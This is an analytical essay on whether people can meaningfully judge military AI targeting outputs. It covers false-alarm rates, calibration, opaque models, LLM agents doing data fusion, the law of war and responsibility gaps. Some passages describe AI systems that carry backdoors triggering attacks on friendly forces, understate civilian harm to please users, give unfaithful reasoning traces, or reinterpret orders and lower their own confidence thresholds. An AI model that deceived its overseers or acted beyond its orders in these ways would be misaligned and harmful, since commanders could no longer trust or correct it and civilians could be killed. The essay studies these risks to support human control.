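When few alarms are correct, people can also start to ignore the correct ones. Cazares describes an American warship off Bahrain in 1987 where someone had switched off an audible radar alarm because the beeping annoyed him. The operator was looking away when the screen warned of an Iraqi jet, and the attack killed 37 sailors.

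Programme managers can still use such a system if they add a second check. Cazares imagines a screener that examines 10,100 pieces of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives. It flags 90 of those and 500 harmless items, so only 15% of its alarms are real. A more expensive machine then examines just the 590 flagged items, and 81% of its alarms are real (88 of 108). By the same logic, a second check as accurate as the vehicle classifier would raise the share of correct alarms on the ordinary road from 28% to 88%.

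This is the best statistical argument for having a person check the machine's output. But the calculation assumes that their mistakes are independent. If the officer looks at the same blurred image, already labeled "military", she'll tend to make the same mistakes as the software. To add much, she needs evidence the software did not use, such as another sensor or a report from a patrol.

### Confidence scores and thresholds

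The screen may show a score of 0.93 next to the truck. This score means a 93% chance that the truck is military only if the software is calibrated, which means that about 93% of the vehicles with that score are military. Testers can establish this only by comparing scores with what the vehicles actually were, using test data similar to the data the software will process in use.

The classifier above could be miscalibrated even with no fault in its software. Suppose the developers tested it on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. In that test, 95% of the alarms would be correct, so the developers could honestly label every alarm "95%". On the ordinary road, 28% of alarms with that label would be correct.

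Unfamiliar conditions can cause the same problem. In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described an experimental target-recognition program that had done well in ideal conditions. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that the developers had trained it to find a single surface-to-air missile seen at a slant, and that the Air Force then asked it to find several missiles from almost directly overhead. It was right about 25% of the time, but its confidence scores indicated that it was right 90% of the time. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. A user who saw only the scores could not have noticed the problem. Recognition software has improved since then, but the same would be true of a better program in conditions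 that were new to it.

An alarm also depends on a threshold, the score above which the software raises one. Route Fifty's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* (2026), which is about American policing, compares the threshold to a control knob. Raising it causes fewer false alarms but also catches fewer threats. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the classifier's false-alarm rate from 5% to 1%, but also cuts the share of military vehicles it detects from 95% to 80%. On the ordinary road there would now be 16 correct alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 62% would be correct, but the classifier would miss four of the twenty military vehicles instead of one.

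The better setting depends on what happens after an alarm. A false alarm does little harm if it only sends a drone to take a closer look, but it can do serious harm if it puts the vehicle on a list of proposed strikes. Doctors make this sort of choice openly, and often accept more false positives in tests for infectious diseases because other people will examine each case. Route Fifty points out that in policing, vendors or agencies often set the thresholds quietly. An officer who doesn't know the threshold, or that someone lowered it last week, can't work out what an alarm means.

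### Changed conditions, deception and blind spots

The battlefield always varies more than the data developers use to train and test a system. Users can't prepare for every variation, but they can learn which ones matter for their system. For a camera, these might be snow, smoke or an unusual angle. For software that detects suspicious patterns of movement, a public holiday might matter more than the weather.

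An enemy will also try to cause mistakes. Rosen and Anderson-Samways list several ways to do this, all of which researchers have demonstrated in experiments with advanced AI models. An enemy may mislead a system for a while by feeding it false sensor data, but an operator who compares several sensors has some chance of noticing. If the enemy has corrupted the training data, the system may have learned slightly wrong behaviour that is hard to detect afterwards. Someone may also have tampered with a model so that it behaves normally in every test but directs attacks at friendly forces when a particular trigger appears. Error rates from testing cannot reveal this kind of tampering, so it helps to know who trained the model and who had access to it.

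Some failures can happen without enemy interference. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that a decision-support system may produce the answers its users want, for example by understating the likely civilian harm when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. A commander who has rejected two estimates as too high should be more suspicious of a lower third one. A system rewarded during training for following existing doctrine may also do badly against an enemy with irregular tactics, which the training data are unlikely to cover.

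The age of the data is hard to judge because one display can combine old and new information. The live video may be seconds old, the list of protected buildings months old, and the training data years old. Users tend to see the newest date. If a map still labels a school as a barracks, fresh video of people going in and out may seem to confirm the label. The officer therefore needs a date for each source that the recommendation depends on.

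She also has to know what the system leaves out. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, gives the example of a system that reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them but doesn't check whether civilians are nearby. Its excellent record of finding and hitting vehicles doesn't measure the harm to bystanders. Databases also leave people out. The American company Clearview AI, which has offered its face-recognition service to Ukraine, claims to have two billion images from Russian social media, according to Wood and colleagues. If a captured man is not in the database, any match the software returns for him is wrong, however high the score.

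Some of the facts a system omits are morally relevant. It may correctly identify an enemy soldier, whom the law allows troops to attack, but have no way to register that he is bathing in a river or enjoying the sunshine. Soldiers have sometimes hesitated in what philosophers call "naked soldier" cases. Wood and Rebera take no position on whether it is wrong to shoot. They argue that developers cannot train a system on every factor that might bear on a decision to kill, so somebody has to know that the decision is still open after the system has produced a correct answer.

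### Operators, commanders, legal advisers and buyers

No one person can know all this, and different people need different parts of it. Operators need the information that bears on the output in front of them, such as the current threshold, the error rates for this type of object, the dates of the sources and the independent checks available. They also need to recognise the signs that a system is near its limits. They can learn these things without knowing how engineers trained the model.

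Commanders decide whether to use a system, where, for how long and within what limits. Wood and Rebera say that a person should not deploy a system without understanding roughly how it functions, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be, because nobody can set sensible limits on unknown mistakes. Someone with a partial understanding should use tighter limits on area and time. Commanders also need to know how many recommendations their staff can properly check in an hour. A unit's own leaders know which of their people understand the system best, but senior commanders often have only a general idea of the system and of the units that will use it. Senior commanders therefore need some of the unit's knowledge to give informed approval.

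Wood and Rebera complicate this advice by treating judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and overload use up. Their example is a commander who can handle the present threats but would lose the ability to judge well if the enemy opened another front. They allow her to hand some tasks, such as launching interceptors at incoming missiles, to an opaque system if no simpler system or human subordinate can take them on. This seems right for a commander who learned the system's limits in advance. But a commander who first turns to an unfamiliar system when she is already overwhelmed has the least attention to spare for its mistakes. It would be safer to learn the system's limits before a crisis, or else to do without the system.

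Legal advisers need to know whether the software's categories match the law's. Israel's Lavender system reportedly marked people as suspected militants. GZERO Media quotes sources who called it "90% accurate", and another who said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom the source did not consider militants. If that source is right, Lavender's output could have been counted as correct when it marked someone who was not a lawful target. Anyone reading the accuracy figure therefore needs to know who decided the right answers in the test. Legal advisers must also know what an estimate of civilian harm includes. It may, for example, cover a building's residents but leave out displaced relatives who arrived last week.

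Buyers have to find out what users cannot discover later, including where the training data came from, how the supplier tested the system, who controls the threshold and whether the supplier may change the model after delivery. Developers may retrain a model every few weeks, so a test report can describe a version that no longer exists. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) says that military procurement procedures exist partly to verify "technical integrity", meaning that a system is safe, fit for service and compliant with regulations. Armed forces that shorten these procedures to keep up with AI lose the chance to get this information. The Cipher Brief advises procurement officers to walk away from a vendor that calls its agent's reasoning proprietary and makes it difficult to audit.

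Dividing the knowledge in this way works only if people pass it on. If the testers used only desert images, and the buyer knows this but an operator in a forest doesn't, the operator's decision is still uninformed. Organising training and testing so that such facts reach the right people is largely a practical matter.

### Opaque models and what explanations can supply

A system is opaque if people can see what goes in and what comes out but not how one leads to the other. Wood and Rebera distinguish opacity in practice from opacity in principle. A model may be opaque in practice because its user lacks the technical training, because it has too many internal connections for anyone to inspect, or because developers replace it before reviewers have finished examining it. A model is opaque in principle if nobody, including its developers, can understand it, for instance because no one can connect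 its internal layers to anything meaningful in the task. Wood and Rebera think virtually all machine-learning systems trained on large datasets are opaque in both ways. Some of their reasons concern what scientists don't yet know, so "in principle" may turn out to be too strong, but it is a fair description of the systems a brigade will face.

People can still make some informed decisions about an opaque model, because testers can count its right and wrong answers without looking inside it. Everything in the table of vehicles comes from such counts. But opacity prevents people from predicting how the model will behave in conditions nobody has tested. Engineers can foresee trouble with deep mud if they know that a program recognises trucks by their wheels, but otherwise they will discover the problem only when the program makes mistakes.

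Explainable AI tries to fill this gap by giving reasons for a model's outputs. An explanation might highlight the parts of an image that most affected the result, which would have shown that the wolf-recognition program was relying on the snow in the background. It might also list the intercepts behind a recommendation so that an analyst can read them. Such explanations can provide leads to check and help a commander decide what limits to set.

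A system's explanation of its output can also be wrong. Wood notes that systems with explanations can be just as opaque in practice as systems without them, and that users have to trust an explanation before it can help them. He adds that a system without explanations may sometimes be more trustworthy, because users can see that they have to investigate for themselves. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that the Pentagon should buy systems with readable reasoning traces, and they rightly ask for the traces to be "faithful", because a language model can produce a sensible paragraph about why it ranked a truck first even if something else determined the ranking. An explanation of one output also doesn't provide an error rate. An officer may learn that the software relied on the shape of the cab and still not know how many civilian trucks have the same cab. It takes experiments to find out whether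 explanations make people better at catching mistakes.

Wood argues that trust has never required transparency. Soldiers trust their comrades even though they can't see into their minds. He proposes that people think of themselves as handlers of opaque systems, much like dog handlers. A pet's owner may be better at sensing that something is wrong with it than an animal psychologist who knows far more about the species. Drivers and pilots develop a similar feel for their machines, and may sense trouble before they can say what it is. Wood accepts that the comparison is only a starting point and that people also need some technical knowledge to predict a system's behaviour.

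Familiarity with a system is useful, but it depends on conditions that targeting often lacks. A tank commander who suspects a problem with the engine soon finds out whether there is one. An officer who approves strikes on distant trucks may never learn which of them were civilian, so a year of experience might teach her only that the system's outputs usually seem plausible. Unlike a dog, a model can also change overnight through a software update. Wood's analogy works best for equipment that a unit trains with often, that changes slowly, and whose mistakes are obvious.

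Plans and predictions pose a different problem for error rates. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, observes that if software identifies a vehicle as a tank, someone can in principle check, and developers can retrain the model if it was wrong. If software proposes a plan or predicts what an enemy commander intends, there may be nothing to check in advance. Even the result may not show whether the output was sound, since a good plan can fail through bad luck and a bad one can succeed. Pfaff suggests asking instead whether the people and machines together fit their environment, meaning that they notice what matters, form plausible explanations, and revise them when events go differently. This is a reasonable way for a headquarters to judge its own planning, but it is much less helpful for deciding about a single strike because it depends on feedback from repeated attempts. Pfaff compares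 commanders to predators, which need to catch only enough prey to survive, but an armed force cannot accept killing people by mistake the way a predator can accept a failed hunt.

### Davidovic's argument about AI agents

So far the officer could, at least in theory, check the output she had to judge. In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) argues that some AI agents make such checking impossible. The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Davidovic focuses mainly on data fusion, the step that combines reports from drones, radars, satellites, patrols and intercepted calls into one picture. If an agent built on a large language model does this work, the people who later approve a strike will be judging a picture the agent composed.

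Armed forces are not known to use a system in the form Davidovic describes. Her main example is Lattice, a battle-management platform from the American company Anduril, and she says there is no public evidence that it has a language-model agent at its centre. But the US Department of Defense's January 2026 strategy calls for agents in "battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has also announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct groups of uncrewed vehicles in plain language.

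The attraction is easy to see. In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander says in ordinary words that there may be a hostage on one of several trucks and asks which one. Older software could not take on this goal in the middle of an operation unless somebody had programmed it beforehand. An agent could search all the available feeds, notice that three cameras had picked up a patch of blue that matches the hostage's clothing, and give a probable answer with reasons. Davidovic names four features that make this possible, and argues that each of them also moves judgment away from people:

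- Initiative. The agent decides which sensors to use and when to ask a person. If it has recorded that tree shade changed the apparent colour of a similar vehicle before, it may go ahead with a lower level of confidence.
- Interpretation. The agent works out what messy and conflicting material means. A drone may show four vehicles while a patrol reports "a small convoy" and an intercepted fuel request suggests another number, and the agent decides what to make of the difference.
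- Goal-orientedness. The agent divides an order into smaller goals and changes their priority as events unfold. It thereby restates what the commander wanted, and the restatement may be wrong.
- Dynamic memory. Earlier observations and decisions affect how the agent treats new ones. Two situations that look the same to an observer may lead to different recommendations, and the observer may not be able to tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

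Other writers share part of this worry. INSS's *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the US National Defense University, warns that a system with behaviour nobody programmed or anticipated can exceed its commander's intent. Davidovic's conclusion goes further, and her argument for it has roughly four steps:

1. People disagree about why human judgment matters in war, but on any view it must at least form part of the explanation and justification of what happened.
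2. Data fusion and intelligence analysis largely determine why a force struck one target and not another.
3. When a language-model agent does this work, the agent takes over the initiative and the interpretation.
4. Human judgment then no longer explains the outcome in any substantial way, even if a person signs the order.

She compares the agent to a police officer who tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the suspect was near a murder scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that proves the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges an innocent man in good faith. To explain the mistake, people would look at what the police officer included and left out, even though the prosecutor made the formal decision.

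Davidovic's claim covers only some agents and uses. *BABL AI Chief Ethics Officer Jovana Davidovic Addresses Agentic AI Risks* (Werner, 2026) reports that, at a February 2026 summit on military AI, she distinguished agents that may remain compatible with meaningful human control from those that are not. Her paper addresses language-model agents that do data fusion or battle management where people may be killed. It leaves out ordinary object recognition on one-way attack drones, where she thinks human involvement can still reduce the danger to civilians. Her four features are a better guide to which group a system belongs to than the label on the product. CSIS's *Lost in Definition* finds that leading technology firms differ on whether an agent needs a language model, a memory or the ability to plan.

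The officer could fill in the table for the vehicle classifier because the software processed every vehicle in the same way. An agent that chooses its own sensors and adjusts its own confidence level poses a new problem because it has no single false-alarm rate. Testers can measure how often it goes wrong across many exercises, but that average may be a poor guide to how likely it is to be wrong in a particular case.

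### Replies to the argument

Davidovic answers three objections. Some people say that developers and testers have already exercised human judgment. She replies that an agent reinterprets its goals and changes its plans so much that the developers' intentions no longer explain any particular result. Others propose that a person should supervise the agent while it works. She thinks no person could follow so much processing in real time, so the supervisor would need another AI system and would then be judging that system's reports. Others point out that a person still makes the final decision, and she answers with the example of the prosecutor.

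A person selected the evidence in that example, which invites a further objection. Commanders have always depended on staff who sort reports and leave most of them out, so if relying on someone else's selection destroys judgment, generals have rarely exercised judgment. Pfaff holds that thinking in a combat unit has always been spread over people, tools and surroundings. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places AI in a development that goes back to experiments of the 1930s and 1940s.

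Davidovic can accept most of this. When intelligence staff select the evidence, somebody has judged that a report doesn't matter, and an investigator can later ask why, but when an AI agent selects it, perhaps nobody has made that judgment. Her argument therefore shows that some person should be able to answer for the selection, though not that the commander must examine the raw reports. An armed force could meet that requirement by keeping analysts who do part of the work themselves and can overrule the agent.

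The person who approves a strike can also do more than Davidovic's prosecutor did. A prosecutor can ask for the whole file, and a defence lawyer has every reason to produce the alibi. A headquarters could have an analyst search the original sources for evidence against striking each proposed target. Nobody could check everything an agent reads, but there is far less evidence about one truck, and a planned strike may leave a day to examine it. Finding what the agent discarded is harder, because an analyst can't ask for an intercept that she doesn't know exists. This reply is fairly strong for a few deliberate strikes, but it is weak when there are hundreds of fast ones.

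Another reply draws on Davidovic's own recommendations. She considers the risk likely impossible to mitigate and a ban on such agents unrealistic, but she recommends, among other things, that some parts of the software directing an agent should not depend on a language model's interpretation. Ordinary code could stop an agent from lowering its confidence level, or make it wait for a person before it drops a source. Limits like these would return some of the initiative to people, but they would also make agents slower and less flexible. Armed forces may not accept that, since speed and flexibility are what make agents attractive.

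Much of the argument holds despite these replies, though Davidovic goes too far when she writes that human judgment becomes ineffectual "in almost any sense and for almost any purpose". If a commander decides that hitting any truck on this road isn't worth the danger to the village, that judgment explains why nothing was hit. But a commander who sees only the agent's answer contributes very little to determining whether this truck carries the hostage.

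To contribute more, she would need to know which sensors the agent used, which reports it set aside, how it resolved conflicts between them, how it interpreted her order, and which earlier observations affected its answer. She would also need to know whether it had lowered its confidence level at any point. The agent's summary can't establish these things because it is another output of the same model. Separate software has to record them as the agent works, and someone must have time to read the record before the strike.

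## Do law and responsibility need a human decision?

Recording what an agent does and reading the record before a strike takes time, and armed forces will accept the delay only if a person really needs to make the decision. There are two main arguments that a person does. The legal argument is that the rules of war require judgments that people have to make. The responsibility argument is that if no person decides, nobody can fairly be blamed when a machine kills the wrong people. A procedure may satisfy one argument and fail the other, because the first concerns what must happen before an attack and the second concerns who answers for it afterwards.

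### The legal argument

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war, has set out the legal argument in detail. ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) reasons roughly as follows:

1. Before an attack, somebody must determine whether the target is a military objective, whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and what precautions are feasible.
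2. The answers depend on the particular situation, so a general description of a type of target can't settle them.
3. These duties fall on people. The treaty rule on precautions, for instance, refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack".
4. People must therefore make these determinations, and must plan attacks so that they are able to.

The claim about particular situations is most convincing for people and everyday objects. A civilian truck that an army has borrowed to move soldiers is a military objective only while the army is using it that way. In sensor data, a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it. Even governments disagree about what a white flag means. Canada and the United States take it as a wish to negotiate, while France and Belgium take it as surrender.

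The claim is weaker for warships, tanks and military radars, because they are nearly always military objectives. The ICRC accepts this and would limit autonomous weapons to such targets. But proportionality depends on the surroundings, since a tank may be parked outside a clinic.

The ICRC also holds that nobody can reduce these assessments to formulas. This is partly a prediction about technology, which better machines might prove wrong, but the claim that the duties fall on people doesn't depend on it. States and armed groups are abstract entities that can act only through people, and a program can't break a treaty or stand trial for doing so. As Article 36 (2015) told diplomats in Geneva, machines do not make "legal judgements". The ICRC allows machines to carry out technical tasks if people assess whether the machines are good enough for a lawful attack. Its position paper covers only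 autonomous weapons, but in a 2025 submission to the UN the ICRC applied the same reasoning to military AI in general.

### Results and means

One argument against requiring a human decision is that the law regulates results and leaves the means open. The treaties forbid attacks on civilians and attacks that would do excessive harm, but they don't specify who or what must judge whether an attack meets those rules. On this view, if a force reliably hits lawful targets and spares civilians, it makes no legal difference whether a person or a program checked the target. The ICRC itself calls the existing rules technology-neutral. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2021) describes the limits that those rules place on autonomous weapons as partly unsettled. In August 2026, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to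 the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed draft treaty elements that would expressly require human judgement and control. An express requirement would be less urgent if every state already read existing law as imposing one.

The proportionality rule compares expected civilian harm with anticipated military advantage, so whether an attack is lawful depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect, and not simply on who died. A commander who expects to kill forty civilians for a trivial gain breaks the rule even if the bomb fails to explode. If forty people die in a building that the commander had good reason to think was empty, the commander may still have complied.

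A weaker version of the reply still holds, because commanders may base their expectations on a machine's estimate, as they do on a staff officer's. The rule does not require them to pick each target or look at each image. The legal argument therefore shows that some person must be able to judge the attack, but not at which stage or in how much detail.

In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler uses this latitude to argue that people can exercise their judgment while planning an operation and setting a system's limits, and that a commander who authorises a system to attack certain kinds of target within those limits has delegated only the execution. The ICRC agrees that the user of an autonomous weapon has to judge beforehand but insists that the judgment must cover every strike the weapon might make, so much depends on whether one judgment can do that.

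The ICRC compares using a weapon whose output people can't understand, predict or explain to firing blind. This comparison goes further than the ICRC's argument justifies, because aiming a weapon and limiting its effects mainly require prediction, which testing can support even for an opaque model.

### Approval given hours before

The legally important moment for an autonomous weapon is when someone activates it. The ICRC treats each of the weapon's later strikes as an attack that began at activation, since that is the last time a person has to act. Similarly, several duties under the rules on landmines apply from the moment someone lays the mine. Whoever activates an autonomous weapon must therefore consider anything that might trigger it, anywhere in its area and for as long as it is active, and allow for reasonably foreseeable changes. A crew can do this for a weapon that responds to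 the signature of one type of submarine in waters without merchant ships, but not for one that searches for utility trucks while families are fleeing in trucks of the same model.

Decision support is different, because the strike can still be stopped after the general signs at noon. The approval is provisional, since the duties to verify the target and to call off the attack if the facts change continue until the attack. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* maintains that human input at earlier stages cannot substitute for control at the point of use. This is too strict as a rule for every case, because some targets, such as a missile silo in an empty desert, will not change between noon and six. But the general needs a positive reason to believe that the facts will stay the same for those six hours. Otherwise, somebody with current information must have the authority to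 stop the strike.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the view that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. An ordinary machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user by stating what the machine will do. A user who follows the manual accepts the consequences, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as the manual states.

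Machines that learn while in use disrupt the usual way of assigning responsibility because they change their own rules. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Nobody, including the manufacturer, could have predicted this.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the idea to war. In Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It has reasons for doing so, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

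- The programmers may have disclosed that the machine could attack the wrong targets. If it has learned from its own experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
- The commander accepted a risk by sending the machine out, but did not control what it chose.
- The machine can't suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Combining the two papers gives this argument:

1. It is fair to blame people for a harm only if they could foresee and control it.
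2. Some machines will do harm that nobody could foresee or control.
3. Nobody can fairly take the blame for that harm.
4. To fight justly, a force must ensure that someone can answer for the deaths it causes.
5. It is therefore wrong to fight with such machines.

Matthias stops at the third step and thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic. Sparrow adds the other two steps. He thinks that killing people when nobody can be held responsible treats them like vermin, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

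*The Start Button Problem* (2025) disputes the claim that nobody has control, arguing that Sparrow's commander has it because he or she could have chosen not to activate the weapon. This argument is good when activating the weapon was reckless. Someone who releases an untested weapon near a village deserves blame for the deaths even without knowing who would die. The argument is weaker if the weapon had passed demanding tests and the commander had set sensible limits, because it is then hard to say what the commander did wrong, even though activating the weapon caused the deaths.

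Sparrow accepts that existing autonomous weapons resemble artillery, where the officer who orders fire is responsible for shells that land off target. His argument concerns machines that choose for reasons of their own. He compares them to child soldiers, who are too independent for their commanders to control but too young to be blamed. A program that recognises vehicles has no such independence, though an AI agent that reinterprets its orders is somewhat closer. Matthias's version of the argument also applies less to a model that developers freeze after training, because testers can study a system that no longer changes and foresee more of its mistakes.

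The responsibility gap is therefore limited to cases where everyone has tested, warned and set limits properly, and the machine still kills people it should not have. Some would call such a case an accident. Sparrow allows for accidents in war, and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame.

### How a human decision could close the gap

Human involvement is supposed to provide someone who can be held responsible. An officer who examines a recommendation before approving it can foresee the result and could have prevented it, so it is fair to hold her responsible. Matthias rejected this solution for a program that diagnoses lung cancer. The program was meant for places without specialists, and he wrote that if every machine could have an expert checking it, nobody would need the machine. His objection doesn't apply to targeting, where software may search thousands of vehicles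 and leave people to check the few it picks out.

Sparrow thought that requiring human approval would avoid the problem only until faster combat and vulnerable radio links pushed armed forces to drop the requirement. He also noticed a difficulty that arises even when a person makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may see only icons, drawn by a computer that has interpreted the radar data and classified certain aircraft as hostile. If an icon is wrong, the pilot makes the final decision on the basis of the computer's mistake.

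An approval closes the responsibility gap only if the person giving it had knowledge, time and the power to refuse. This follows from Matthias's own conditions, because someone who doesn't know the relevant facts can't foresee the harm, and someone who can't refuse has no alternative to choose. Both conditions take time to meet, since an officer can't base her decision on facts she has no chance to read.

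The Cove, an Australian Army forum for professional discussion, describes a scenario that shows how these conditions can fail. At 02:47, an allied country's system recommends a strike with a confidence score of 0.94. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met have studied the target's movements for sixteen hours. The commander has ninety seconds to approve the strike, including thirty for the legal adviser. The commander asks whether they are working to the ally's standard or their own, puts one question to the allied intelligence staff, and approves.

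The Cove tells its readers that they can say no, so the commander has the power to refuse. But it is difficult to review sixteen hours of analysis in ninety seconds. The strike in the scenario goes well. If it had killed a family, the commander would have been responsible for agreeing to decide under those conditions, but only slightly responsible for the analysts' mistake.

### The moral crumple zone

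People who lack these conditions may still be blamed, and so become moral crumple zones. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) points out that a moral one protects the technology's reputation while the nearest operator takes the blame.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no gauge that directly showed the water level. The operators concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble began. Less than two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

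The crash of Air France Flight 447 is closer to military practice because an automatic system handed control to humans in a crisis. The plane crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot had disconnected, and one pilot had raised the nose when he should have lowered it. The two junior pilots had spent most of their careers monitoring automated aircraft, and neither could feel what the other was doing with the controls. The stall warning stopped when the angle became so extreme that the computer rejected the reading, and it started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. Airbus had begun replacing the sensors on this model, but not yet on this aircraft. American news coverage nevertheless focused on the pilots' failure to understand what was happening.

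Elish acknowledges that both crews made serious mistakes, but argues that they had much less control than the blame implied. She also distinguishes this from ordinary scapegoating, because the arrangement directs blame towards the operator. Regulators treat an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so after a handover only the pilot can be judged to have failed. A rule that an officer must approve each strike can have the same effect, because the software only makes a recommendation and the officer formally makes the decision.

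Elish studies how the press and public assign blame, not legal liability, and a few famous civilian accidents can't show how often operators are blamed. She gives a counterexample in the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians could not see the fault, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Blame seems most likely to fall on the operator when an accident is sudden and public and the operator was visibly doing something, as is the case in many mistaken strikes.

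Without an approval step, perhaps nobody answers for the deaths. A badly designed step can replace that injustice with another by making a junior officer answer for a system that other people built, bought and ordered her to use. Filler warns of senior leaders who push accountability down the ranks by pleading that they lacked knowledge or control.

### Commanders and states

Hardly anyone disputes that responsibility must stay with people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that states in the UN talks have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that weapons must operate within a responsible chain of command. But SIPRI's *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* found that participants in the policy debate had paid little attention to how anyone would be held responsible in practice.

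Filler denies that AI creates a responsibility gap. If one appears, he blames "deliberate or negligent institutional choice". Under US Navy regulations, a captain is responsible if her crew negligently hits another ship while she is asleep, because she had to build a crew that could act safely without her. Filler applies the same standard to commanders who use AI, and compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to opening fire based on an unverified report.

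This rule is sensible for deciding who should keep a command, since the Navy may dismiss a captain without proving that she knew what was happening. Criminal courts require more proof. The legal doctrine of command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper about autonomous cyber weapons, describes how the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia handled the case of the Bosnian Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić. The appeals judges rejected a negligence standard and required information that had put the superior on notice of offences, holding that "the knowledge of any kind of risk, however low, does not suffice". Under that standard, knowing only that a system could go wrong would not be enough to make a commander liable.

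The International Criminal Court's treaty sets a broader test for military commanders, who may be liable if they "should have known". But a very fast system may give no warning before it does harm. And if a machine makes a mistake that no subordinate intended or recklessly allowed, there may be no crime for the commander to have prevented.

States are easier to hold responsible. Under Article 4 of the international rules on state responsibility, a state answers for the acts of its own organs, including its armed forces, whether a person or a program carried them out. Malik and colleagues point out that many writers instead use the test for groups outside the state, which is much harder to meet. In its *Nicaragua* judgment, the International Court of Justice held that even financing and equipping rebels and selecting their targets did not make a state responsible for what they did. Under that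 test, a government that gives targeting software to an allied militia might escape responsibility for the militia's strikes, but not for its own army's.

The law professor Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", which would make states responsible for harm by autonomous weapons when no individual is guilty. This could compensate victims, but it would not identify who should have acted differently. Malik and colleagues add that a state can determine internally who authorised an operation without telling the public. States also have a separate duty to prevent and suppress violations, as researchers noted on the ICRC's blog (2023), so a government that refuses to investigate a suspected violation breaches that duty.

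### Spreading and accepting responsibility

Another view is that it is a mistake to look for a single culprit. Reed observes in *Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War* that accountability problems arise throughout an autonomous weapon's life. Developers might answer for hiding a known weakness, buyers for accepting poor tests, and commanders for using the system in conditions it was not designed for.

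People who share responsibility can each point to someone else. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) warns that when designers, engineers, controllers and politicians share it, none of them may take full responsibility for what happened, and sharing becomes a way to evade it. The danger is real if they share one vague duty to behave responsibly. It is much smaller if each has a specific task, such as reporting test failures, and investigators can establish whether they did it. One person's blame also doesn't reduce another's, so a commander's recklessness is no less serious because a developer was reckless too.

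Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest instead that a person of high standing could accept responsibility in advance by signing a "blank check". This partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness, because the person has agreed to be held responsible. It would also give victims' relatives someone to confront. But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make someone guilty, and no criminal court should convict a minister for an error the minister had no part in.

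### One mistaken strike

At two in the afternoon, a brigade commander approves a strike on a warehouse that a decision-support system has identified as an ammunition store. He has read the file, which includes footage of soldiers unloading crates and an estimate that there are no civilians inside. At half past five, families fleeing shelling move into the building. At eight, the watch officer has ninety seconds to confirm the strike, and she is free to refuse. Her screen still shows the morning's estimate of no civilians because a software update has frozen the data feed. The developer had warned the defence ministry's buying office that updates could do this, but the office never told the brigade. The officer confirms, and the strike kills fourteen civilians and destroys a few crates of rifle ammunition.

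On the legal argument, the commander's judgment may have been reasonable at two o'clock, but somebody had to be able to judge the warehouse at eight. The brigade gave the officer that job without current information. If a drone was available to look at the building, a check was feasible, and the commander who planned the strike without one is mainly responsible. Someone who thinks the law does not specify how a target must be checked would have accepted an automatic check that worked. The brigade's automatic check did not work, so the two sides would disagree only if the brigade had had a reliable feed.

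Matthias and Sparrow would find no responsibility gap here, since the developer and the buying office both knew about the fault. If thorough tests had missed it, Matthias's reasoning would leave nobody to blame, whereas Sparrow could treat the deaths as an accident, like those from a faulty shell. *The Start Button Problem* implies that the commander and the officer had control in either case because they chose to go ahead. That is too harsh on the officer, who could have refused but had no reason to, and had little chance of finding one in ninety seconds. Elish's cases suggest that the first press reports would blame her anyway.

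Filler would hold the commander responsible for the whole procedure, and the army could reasonably remove him. A criminal conviction is much less likely. He had no reason to suspect an offence, and an officer who honestly believed the building was empty probably didn't commit one. The strike is attributable to the state even though the feed had frozen, and the state has broken the law if the brigade failed to take feasible precautions.

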